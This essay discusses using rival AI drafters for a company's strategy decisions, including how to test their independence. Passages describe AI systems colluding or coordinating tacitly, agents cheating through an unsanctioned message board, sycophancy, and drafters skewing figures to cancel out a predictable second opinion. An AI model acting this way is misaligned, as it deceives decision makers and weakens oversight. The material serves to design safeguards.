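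Ghanem's test for this is a canary, a harmless false item planted to see where it turns up. Staff could put a made-up severance figure in a test copy of the files and count how many drafts use it without comment. Separate search tools would help with outside information. For the company's own files, it is better to have each draft cite the source document for every important figure, so that executives can see when three estimates come from one survey.

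Some checks don't depend on a model. A spreadsheet that calculates the cost of every option over ten years, with an allowance for overruns in each, would have exposed the uneven costing in the foundry's first paper, whatever text the drafter had learned from. The weakness of such tools, as Ghanem says of their equivalents in software, is that they cover very little, and this spreadsheet can't find a buyer, for example.

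The brief is the hardest thing to make independent. Ghanem describes a 2026 study that tested AI-written programs much as Knight and Leveson had tested students' programs. Five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same missile-interceptor program. Combining three versions by vote cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, but many versions still failed together, mostly where the shared specification was difficult or ambiguous.

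The other study tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on how they prompted them. This matters when choosing between separately developed drafters and separately instructed ones. Different instructions produce more varied options, but, at least for code, they reduced shared errors much less than different models did. However, the researchers compared only three styles of prompting, and an instruction to get rid of the foundry is more distinctive than a change in prompting style.

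Adding drafters does not protect against an outright mistake in the brief, because they all follow it. Suppose the operations director writes the brief and adds a requirement the executives never asked for, that the pump lines must never depend on outside castings. Every drafter then rules out the sale, and the company loses its best option without any disagreement between the drafts that might have exposed the mistake. Ghanem argues that a panel of any size judges work against "a specification it did not write and cannot question".

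Language models can point out that a constraint is expensive, so "cannot" is a little strong. The company could ask each drafter which constraint would be most useful to remove and what the company would gain. But a drafter has no authority to decide whether the pump maker needs its own castings. Ghanem leaves that decision to whoever owns the requirement, which here means the executives. They should read and approve the brief before it goes out, and ideally someone other than its author would check it for constraints that nobody asked for.

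### A check that staff can run

Ghanem argues that a company should measure independence for each pair of systems, because different vendor names are weak evidence that two systems are independent. Suppose the pump maker has three drafting products, A, B and C.

1. Staff ask each vendor which model and version its product uses, which base model lies behind any fine-tuned version, which search tool it relies on, and whether the vendor will announce changes. The vendors of A and B name the same model. C's vendor names another.
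2. From the files of old decisions, with the results removed, staff choose 100 estimates that the company can now check, such as severance costs and the savings from new machines. Each product makes all 100 in fresh sessions.
3. Staff count a miss whenever an estimate was more than 20% too optimistic, so that two misses on the same item are errors in the same direction. They then count the misses that each pair of products shares.
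4. They repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model.

Suppose A and B each miss 20 of the 100, and C misses 25. If A and B failed independently, we would expect both to miss the same 4 of the 100 (20% of 20%). Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, adapted to two drafters, divides the number of shared misses by this expected number, so a ratio of 1 means independence.

| Pair | Shared misses | Expected if independent | Ratio | First product's misses that the second gets right |
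|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 4 | 4.3 | 3 of 20 |
| A and C | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 10 of 20 |
| B and C | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 11 of 20 |

B catches only three of A's mistakes, while C catches half of them even though it is the least accurate of the three. All three products count as about 1.59 independent drafters under the formula for the effective number of drafters, and A and C alone count as about 1.55. The company could stop asking B for cost estimates and lose almost nothing. It might still use B to suggest options if it gave B a very different brief.

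Some shared misses are bad luck, such as a strike that no drafter could have foreseen. This kind of luck affects every pair, so a comparison between pairs is more reliable than any single ratio. A sample of 100 estimates is enough to expose a near-duplicate but too small for fine distinctions. Ten shared misses could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 5% and 18%, and 5% is the rate expected if A and C were independent. The real uncertainty is larger still, because estimates from the same decision tend to go wrong together.

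Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each type of fault. A and C might be nearly independent on severance costs but make the same mistakes about how quickly new machines reach full output. The company would then know where to pay for a human estimate. Ghanem also advises keeping the test questions confidential and changing them occasionally, because anyone who knows them can prepare a system to pass.

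If the company has too few old decisions, it could use Tieman and Markou's compression measure as a rougher test. Staff could save each product's answers to a fixed set of prompts and check after every update whether two products have started to write more alike. The results could help staff decide when to run the full test again, though they would not measure errors in cost estimates.

Six months later, C's vendor might switch to the model behind A and B without changing the product's name or price. If C then shared as many misses with A and B as they share with each other, the company would be paying three vendors for the equivalent of about 1.1 drafters. It would find out only by running a new test or getting an honest answer from the vendor.

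## Drafters that coordinate or write to be chosen

Three drafters could all omit the sale of the foundry because their models share a blind spot. They could also omit it strategically, and the remedy depends on how they do it. In explicit collusion, the drafters exchange messages, perhaps through a shared folder, and agree to leave the sale out. In tacit coordination, they exchange nothing, but each expects the others to favour automation and gains by doing the same. Even drafters that compete with each other can all recommend automation, because each has guessed that the executives want to read about it.

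### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Drexler's scheme relies on untrustworthy AI systems to check one another, so it fails if they deceive people together. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats Drexler's 2019 argument that designers can prevent this. The argument starts from the idea that a joint deception needs the cooperation of every system that could expose it. Drexler lists six circumstances that make this cooperation harder to arrange.

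| What makes collusion harder | Do the pump maker's rival drafts have it? |
|---|---|
| Many participants | No, there are only three drafters |
| A single defector can ruin the scheme | Yes for a missing option, less so for a slanted estimate |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Depends on the models and briefs |
| Few channels of communication | Yes, if drafting is really blind |
| One-off decisions that the others cannot observe | Yes, if drafters have no memory and cannot read old drafts |
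| No shared knowledge of the situation | Less so if the brief mentions the rivals |

A deception is more likely to be exposed when it involves more drafters, because any of them might reveal it. If each drafter would independently go along with a deception 80% of the time, a drafter that needs two others to stay silent would succeed 64% of the time, and one that needs ten would succeed 11% of the time.

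Drexler then argues that these circumstances are easy to create, because a careful organisation would want most of them anyway. The scheme already includes diverse proposers and critics, and a fixed model that starts each task afresh gives stable results. Even a selfish system should then expect to lose more than it gains by deceiving. Drexler concludes only that some arrangements of untrustworthy systems resist collusion, though others do not.

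The table's last row involves a trade-off, because telling drafters that they have rivals may encourage them to compromise but also gives them knowledge they could use to coordinate. The pump maker could say that rivals exist without revealing the rivals' models or briefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain. They would not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others reason, and would cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. They would not need similar goals either, because any goals short of exact opposites leave room for a deal, and he doubted that developers could train systems to have exactly opposite goals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* later took up the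 same objection.

Drexler replied that ruling out every possible arrangement would take something like a theorem, and that the objection depends on treating intelligence as a mind with goals. A language model trained to predict text can be very capable without having any goals to bargain for. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either, and accepted that developers might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate. The remaining question was whether weak systems could protect the world from stronger ones. The pump maker doesn't need them to do that, so the concession matters more to it than the objection.

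Other readers worried about copies of one model, which may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that a designer must sometimes count several copies as one source of information, but pointed out that copies that cannot communicate cannot coordinate on anything new. An auditor can also rerun a copy from a saved state with altered inputs and see whether its answer changes suspiciously. This check would work for separately instructed drafters if the vendor allows it.

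A channel can appear by accident, however. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat during one week in July. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that this should not be surprising, since developers train agents to coordinate on large coding tasks, and claims that very simple precautions would have stopped it. One reader objected to the title because collusion ordinarily means a secret agreement, whereas the investigators found that the agents rarely tried to hide from people. A company that watches only for secrecy could miss drafters that share notes openly.

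### Coordination without messages

Most experiments on tacit coordination concern prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales and profits. Each was told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not send messages to the other. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

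Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then charged more. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the main result holds with GPT-5.2 and when the firms use different kinds of pricing agents.

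Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether mixing models from different developers helps. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. The score below is 0% if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would.

| Models running the four sellers | Average score |
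|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| One of each developer's | 2% |
| Four GPT | −15% |

The GPT sellers were not competing, and their prices usually drifted so high that customers left. The mixtures scored 31% on average, compared with 40% for markets with a single model, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one model from each developer looks encouraging, but its advantage is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. Using models from different developers therefore does not reliably prevent coordination, and Gemini and Claude coordinated better together than either did in a single-model market.

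Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested conditions closer to Drexler's, using a version of DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that valued future profits and saw each other's prices charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed the markup.

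Adding sellers slowed agreement, and five agents never settled within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues report that four agents charged only 11% more than the competitive price, but that figure uses the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a lower competitive price for four sellers in what appears to be the same market, which would put the gap at about 23%. Using more AI systems may therefore protect a company less than Drexler's list suggests.

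All of these experiments are close to a worst case for blind drafting, because the sellers met hundreds of times, usually saw what their rivals had done, and could punish a price cut in the next round. Drafters that write once, without seeing each other's work, can't respond to each other this way. But if the pump maker files each quarter's drafts where the next quarter's drafters can read them, it recreates part of the pricing game. It should keep old drafts out of the files drafters can read, and check whether a vendor's product retains anything from earlier commissions.

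Models can also match each other's choices in a single round. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions with several equally good answers and compared their choices with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched one another at least as well as people did, and models from the same family matched more often. Their lead over people was largest when the instructions were simply to pick an answer, and it shrank when the instructions were to coordinate. More reasoning did not help. Much of this apparent coordination is probably just similarity between the models.

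Tacit coordination also needs a shared gain. Sellers all gain from higher prices, but it is less obvious what three strategy drafters would all gain. Most plausibly, it would be a larger role for AI in the company's next strategy, so executives should be most suspicious when the drafters agree on that.

Reading the drafters' reasoning will not settle whether they are coordinating. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models in pricing games. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misdescribed how it reached its prices, while the model whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Forbidding coordination in the brief has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini, but Lee describes another experiment in which a prohibition in the prompt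 failed and outside enforcement worked.

### Writing for the reader

A contest can distort drafts even if the drafters never coordinate. Suppose three drafters care only about being chosen, and they know that executives who see both options would choose automation 70% of the time and the sale 30% of the time. If all three propose automation, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A drafter that switched to the sale would have only a 30% chance, so none switches. If there were four drafters and all proposed automation, each would have a 25% chance, so a drafter would have a better chance by switching to the sale.

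In general, when *n* drafters each write to be chosen, none of them proposes an option that executives would choose less than 1/*n* of the time. With only a few drafters, executives therefore don't see the options they would resist most, including any that would turn out to be right.

Drafters can apply this rule only if they know which way the executives lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what happens when an AI adviser knows which way a person leans. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much effort to put in. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted with an AI system for about three minutes, and by default their opening message revealed which way they leaned.

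The AI system was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's existing leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount flattery and still pick up useful information. The chats made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers told the AI system to be more supportive, the convergence weakened but did not reverse, and people rated the advice as less useful and less enjoyable. Customers' preferences may therefore limit flattery to some extent.

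This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about a contest. Nobody had trained the AI system in the experiment to win a comparison with rivals, and a three-minute chat about a small bonus is very different from a decision about a €35 million closure. The researchers also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their average sycophancy was similar. If the pump maker's brief reveals that the chief executive favours automation, all three drafters may favour it too, whoever developed them. The company can easily leave the preference out of the brief, although old minutes and emails in its files may reveal it anyway.

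A drafter can also win by arguing better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

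The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

That suggests a page limit for drafts, though the evidence is indirect, because Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together and studied conversations instead of documents. A tight limit would also give a drafter an excuse to omit an option, so the pump maker could limit the argument for each option to a page and leave the list of options and the supporting figures unlimited. The limit needs to be the same for every drafter, because otherwise one could win by writing more.

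### An adviser who expects a second opinion

Drafters may also change their figures if they can predict what a rival will say. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants a decision to land on a target *r*. The decision maker starts with an estimate *μ*₀, hears the adviser, and with probability *p* also consults an AI system whose answer *S* the adviser can predict. The decision maker then takes a weighted average of everything they have. The adviser's best recommendation is

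*r* + (*r* − *μ*₀)/*k* + Δ(*r* − *S*)

Here *k* is the weight on the adviser relative to the decision maker's own estimate. The second term corrects for that estimate, and the third pushes against the AI system's answer. The strength of this push, Δ, rises with *p* and is greatest when the decision maker trusts the AI system moderately, because there is no need to offset an answer the decision maker ignores and no way to offset one they trust fully.

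Suppose a drafter wants the executives to spend €20 million on automating the assembly lines, which is also the executives' own first guess. The drafter knows that a second drafter would say €14 million and that the executives give equal weight to all the figures they have.

| Chance of a second opinion | The drafter recommends | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €20 million | €20 million | – |
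| 50% | €21.8 million | €20.9 million | €18.6 million |
| 100% | €26 million | – | €20 million |

If the second opinion is certain, the drafter cancels it completely, and the executives spend exactly what the drafter wanted. If it is uncertain, no single figure works in both cases. A company that always commissions the same predictable second draft may therefore gain nothing from it. It would do better to vary the second model or its brief without warning, because a drafter cannot offset what it cannot predict. (If the first drafter's target happens to be right, the same unpredictability makes the decision slightly worse.)

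The model has only one strategic adviser. If the second drafter also wanted its own figure to prevail, no pair of recommendations would satisfy both, and each exaggeration would provoke a larger one. By contrast, when executives choose one plan and reject the rest, opposed drafters have an incentive to move closer together. This is a reason not to set a budget by averaging the drafters' figures, at least when drafters have a stake in the answer.

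Real executives may notice exaggeration, whereas the decision maker in the model takes each figure at face value. The evidence that people behave like the model's decision maker comes from a forecasting game with 69 participants. When they had advice from two AI sources, they gave weight to both and about a third to their own first guess. Liu and Sinchaisri also had one source shift its advice by a simple fixed rule to offset the other's error. This made the final forecasts more accurate on average because the rule aimed at the true value, but a drafter could use the same method to steer a decision toward a worse target.

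### What to reward

AI systems have no use for a bonus, but other rewards still affect them. Developers train models on ratings, customers renew contracts with the vendors they like, and a brief can tell a drafter how the company will score its work.

Paying drafters when their option is accepted is the easiest rule to run and probably the worst, because it rewards them for guessing what the executives want. A company can adopt this rule unintentionally by renewing its contract with whichever vendor wrote the winning paper.

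Although paying for later results seems fairer, a vendor that receives a share of the gains still benefits from persuasion, because the company sees results only for the option it adopts. Drexler's adviser optimised for results has the same incentive. If all the drafters share one bonus, none gains by exposing another's mistake. The company could score forecasts for accuracy, but a drafter biased against closure could predict that closure would be disastrous, and nobody could check that forecast if the executives then rejected closure. It is safer to score forecasts that the company can check whatever it decides, such as next year's price of castings.

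A bonus for useful options that the other drafters missed fits Drexler's argument best, because it rewards a single drafter that departs from the others. If two rivals each propose automation 90% of the time, a third drafter that proposes it will be the only one to do so just 1% of the time. If they each propose a sale 20% of the time, a third drafter that proposes one will be alone 64% of the time. If all three reason this way and propose the sale, none earns the bonus, but the executives still hear about the buyer.

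Drafters paid for unique options might submit filler, such as a plan to turn the foundry into a museum. The company could therefore pay only for options that the executives consider worth costing in full. Their preferences would then affect payment again, but the standard for costing an option is much lower than the standard for choosing it. Drafters might also neglect obvious options such as closure and automation, so every brief should still require a full costing of both.

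None of these studies tested such rules on strategy drafts. A cautious company would pay each vendor the same fee whichever draft it chose, add the bonus for missed options, and rehire vendors based on the accuracy of their past forecasts.

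## Rival advice from human advisers

Leaders have long asked people for competing advice. The best-documented cases come from American foreign policy, where the advisers had budgets and careers to protect. Researchers have also run experiments in which groups argue over business plans before choosing one.

### George's multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which a president organises the disagreement that already exists among government departments into a balanced debate, listens to it and then decides. He preferred this to letting the departments bargain, which favours the strongest one, or having a central staff suppress the disagreement.

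*The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) lists the conditions that George settled on for rival advice to work. The advocates must hold sufficiently different views, and none may have a large advantage in influence, information, analytical staff or skill at persuasion. The president must take part, and there must be enough time for a real argument.

The president presides over the debate as a magistrate and makes the final decision. A senior aide, the custodian, runs the process and steps in when one side is outmatched. George thought the custodian should not also advise the president, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's power or carry out decisions, because those jobs would conflict with running a fair debate. At the pump maker, this would rule out having the operations director issue the briefs.

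The usual example compares two decisions on Vietnam. As Pfiffner recounts in *Presidential Decision Making* (2005), Eisenhower had his advisers debate in front of him in 1954 and decided not to commit ground troops. Johnson discouraged debate in 1965 and escalated the war.

In a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George says the 1954 debate over intervening in Indochina was unusually vigorous but concedes that nobody in it had an adequate analysis to argue from. General Ridgway was preparing a detailed study against intervention, but he seems to have submitted it after Eisenhower had already decided. Eisenhower may therefore have reached a good decision without reading a proper rival analysis.

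By one account, Lyndon Johnson asked his advisers for all the options, and they still converged on bombing North Vietnam. According to others, he had made it clear that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If both are true, the advisers behaved much like AI systems drafting options after finding the chief executive's preference in the company's files.

### Destler's objection

In *Comment*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, I. M. Destler (1972) complained that George had carefully defined the custodian's job but paid little attention to how anyone would get the power to do it. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, who held a similar post under Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than the job would require.

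Destler also doubted that a debate can be balanced when the advocates must carry out the result. He quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. The president will listen more to the official who has to implement the decision, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake.

George wrote a rejoinder at the time and returned to the subject thirty years later with Eric Stern. In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), they concluded that the practices of multiple advocacy had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for an easy evaluation. Their conclusion calls for some caution because George had invented the system. Uneven use is also roughly what one would expect if Destler was right that the custodian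 lacked power.

Moens's 1988 doctoral thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, offers a more independent test. It examined four decisions from the first two years of the Carter presidency, when the White House came close to George's model. They included an arms control proposal and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found the basic principles sound, but found that the process did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. In those cases the custodian could improve matters by joining the debate, which George had advised against.

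The same thing could happen at the pump maker if three models all recommend automation. Moens's evidence suggests that the person running the process may then have to ask for the best plan without a foundry.

### The Team B exercise

The clearest historical test of rival drafting took place in 1976. The US intelligence agencies regularly assessed Soviet nuclear forces in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed these assessments understated Soviet progress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes the board's response.

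In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, consented. It was an election year, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) describes the experiment as a concession to the right wing of Ford's party.

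Bush's representatives set up three teams of outside experts, and board members actively helped choose them. One team studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually call Team B. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes opened by handing out a letter from a board member setting out the experiment's purpose. The people who doubted the official estimate had therefore helped choose the team that would challenge it and had written part of that team's brief.

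The outsiders worked from the same classified data as the agencies' analysts. The two sides drafted separately, with only occasional contact, then met for three formal confrontations.

They differed most over what the Soviet Union wanted. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, the official estimate mentioned that Soviet leaders thought about winning wars, but it still judged both countries' forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. Pipes's team argued that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, so the American doctrine was the wrong standard.

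The Senate committee thought the two technical teams had contributed constructively, with real give and take. It was much less impressed by the team on objectives, which had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to the current one. The agencies had also sent relatively junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate outsiders, the imbalance George had warned about. Somebody then leaked a garbled account of the dispute to the press. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, count leaks and confusion among the symptoms of a group whose members disagree too much.

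The committee declined to say which side was right. Wallop reasonably objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He also had grounds to criticize the official estimates, which had predicted first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it would not substantially exceed that number, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority.

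Later evidence nevertheless contradicted Pipes's team. According to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*, the scholar Raymond Garthoff concluded, after the government had declassified most of the records, that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. The team had described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and had predicted a military build-up at an awesome pace. The exercise still has admirers, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical mistakes the team identified persist today. Both views can be partly true, because a drafter can correctly identify mistakes in earlier papers and still write a worse one.

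### Who picks the rival

The Senate committee's most serious criticism was that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. The board thought the estimates were too relaxed, helped to choose people who agreed with it, and received a more alarming estimate. Choosing the rival drafter is a form of agenda control because it can shape the conclusion without anyone withholding data or altering a sentence.

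Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that it made sense to pick people who disagreed with past estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had misled. A similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the "missile gap", an earlier and mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. Moynihan's argument is a good reason to hire a critic, but a critic chosen this way provides weak evidence, because anyone could have predicted the conclusion from the list of names.

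The problem arises even when every drafter is honest. Suppose five models would estimate the cost of closing the foundry at €30 million, €33 million, €35 million, €38 million and €44 million, and the first draft used the €35 million model. An operations director who wants to keep the foundry orders a second opinion from the €44 million model, and the executives settle on the average, €39.5 million. If a finance director who wants to close it orders one from the €30 million model instead, they settle on €32.5 million. Either way, the executives have a real second draft from a separate developer, but a colleague has changed the figure by choosing which model to use.

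A biased adviser can still be worth hearing. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) models a leader choosing between two advisers. One has views similar to the leader's, but information that is imprecise or overlaps with what the leader already knows. The other is more biased but has better or more independent information. Pipes's team was a poor choice by this standard, because it had strong views and, apart from its members' own expertise, the same information as the analysts it was checking.

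The Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels and stricter monitoring by whoever commissions them. Monitoring by the board would not have helped much, since the board was the one with an opinion. The pump maker would be safer choosing all its drafters and approving all their briefs before anyone sees a draft. If an executive later dislikes the results and asks for another draft, the other executives should know who asked for it and what the instructions were.

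### Experiments on arguing over a plan

Management researchers have mainly tested two ways of building disagreement into a decision: devil's advocacy, in which one side attacks a plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposed plans. Cosier points out that only dialectical inquiry requires someone to specify an alternative plan, and suggests that criticism alone might bring the same benefits.

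The best-known comparison is a 1986 laboratory study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan. Groups of business students used dialectical inquiry, used devil's advocacy, or talked until they reached a consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept their own decisions.

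*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers an explanation for the gain in quality, which is that arguing seems to help a group use what its members already know. Groups that used either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, but consensus groups did not.

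Other studies compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with unchallenged expert advice. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory research found firmer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research showed both methods improve on unchallenged expert advice.

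This matters for the pump maker because a critic costs less than a second set of options. A critic might well be enough if the main worry is that the first draft estimates the cost of closure unfairly. It is less likely to be enough if the worry is a missing option, because a critic could refute the draft's claimed savings from automation without ever thinking to look for a buyer.

The loss of satisfaction is not inevitable. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and this time its participants were also the most satisfied. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied two samples of top management teams and found that conflict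 had consistent but contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how well people accepted them. Acceptance matters at the pump maker because the executives who lose the argument about the foundry may have to run whatever replaces it.

An older experiment by Joseph Bower is closer to an investment decision. It simulated 58 capital budgeting committees of three Harvard MBA candidates each, and gave the members of some committees conflicting interests. George drew on it in 1972 and accepted that conflict could help a group solve a problem but that severe conflict could stop it from agreeing. He noted that Bower's committees had to decide by majority or unanimity, and suspected that a leader with the final say could keep the benefit of conflict and avoid deadlock. A chief executive who chooses among rival drafts fits that suggestion well, though Bower's experiment did not test the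 suggestion.

### Dissenters who mean it

A devil's advocate may not believe the argument they are making, and the audience knows this. Renshon and Renshon note that a true dissenter tries to build a coalition and block the majority, whereas an appointed one is unlikely to do either. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported experiments in which sincere dissent prompted more and better ideas in a group than an assigned devil's advocate did.

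Sincere dissenters can be excluded or ignored. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly argued against bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months. George Ball also dissented and stayed, but President Johnson reportedly marginalised his views. James Thomson, a former official, called this the "domestication" of dissenters, who become a familiar part of the meeting but have no effect on its outcome. In 1980, Jimmy Carter gave final approval to a disastrous attempt to rescue hostages in Iran just after the plan's one sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, had left town.

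An AI drafter given its own instructions resembles an appointed devil's advocate. If the company tells it to get rid of the foundry and it proposes a sale, the executives learn that a sale is probably the best way to do that. A sale proposed by a drafter with a neutral brief is stronger evidence for selling, because that drafter ranked the sale above keeping the foundry. Varied instructions are still a better way to get unusual options, so a company that assigns roles to most of its drafters should leave at least one free to recommend any option. It is not yet clear whether a model's unprompted disagreement stimulates people's thinking as a sincere colleague's does.

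### Which lessons apply to AI drafters

Sorensen's difficulty mostly disappears with AI drafters. Rejecting a model's plan does not humiliate a colleague, and a model has no career to lose by contradicting the chief executive, although its training may still incline it to agree. The pump maker can also equalize resources in an afternoon by giving every drafter the same files, page limit and computing budget, which human departments would fight over. Equal resources cannot make a weak model as good as a strong one, so the company should start with models of similar ability.

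George's other conditions are no easier to meet than before. Models can write their drafts in minutes, but the executives still have to find time for the argument and take part in it. Destler's objection also still applies, because the foundry's managers can ignore a decision even if the drafters cannot, and they can lobby for the draft they prefer. Whoever runs the process will need the chief executive's support to show the executives the other drafts in full.

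Rival human advisers can offer a company different ways of thinking and unwritten knowledge, which it cannot easily buy from AI vendors. Pipes's team read the same files as the agencies' analysts and came to a very different conclusion, because its members had spent their careers thinking differently about the Soviet Union. Three models that read the foundry's files may well come to the same conclusion, because they learned from much of the same text. They also know only what somebody has written down. A retired castings manager who spends two days on the problem may write a worse paper than any of the models, but he might remember which competitor has been short of furnaces since the spring.

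## The cost of choosing between rival drafts

The executives receive three drafts on the foundry. One recommends automation based on savings over ten years, and another recommends closure based on savings over five. The third recommends a sale, at a price that depends on a guess about the buyer's order book. The executives now know about the buyer, but they must reconcile three sets of assumptions before they can choose.

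Reading the drafts is the cheapest part of choosing between them. If six executives each spend ten hours reading, at €500 an hour, the company pays €30,000. Reconciling the drafts takes longer because someone has to put every plan on the same period, castings price and allowance for overruns. The work also grows faster than the number of drafts, because three drafts make three pairs to compare and six make fifteen. The company can set some assumptions in the brief, but any mistake in them then affects every draft. It can give the comparison to another AI system, but that system's output then determines what the executives see.

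The foundry loses €500,000 a month, so postponing the decision by a month costs over fifteen times as much as reading the drafts.

Executives who struggle to judge the content may also choose on style. *LLMartini* (2025), which presents a tool for combining several models' answers, reports interviews in which users said they were more inclined to adopt an answer that contained a surprise, because it made the model seem more thorough. A surprising strategy could appeal for the same reason even if it were a bad one. People also like agreement. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment on charitable giving, participants rated advisers as less manipulative the more those advisers agreed with them, although the advice did not change how much they gave.

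Or the executives may trust none of the drafts and carry on as before, which is usually easiest. For the foundry, this is also the worst option, because even automation, when costed fairly, gains €15 million over doing nothing.

For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers about the strain of supervising AI. According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, workers felt most productive with three tools at once, and those who had to oversee AI closely reported 19% more information overload. The data are self-reported and were collected by a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Supervising tools all day is also different from reading three drafts once, so the survey only weakly supports a limit of three drafts.

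### What a second opinion does

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI system's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another person. In the next experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that it came from another AI system.

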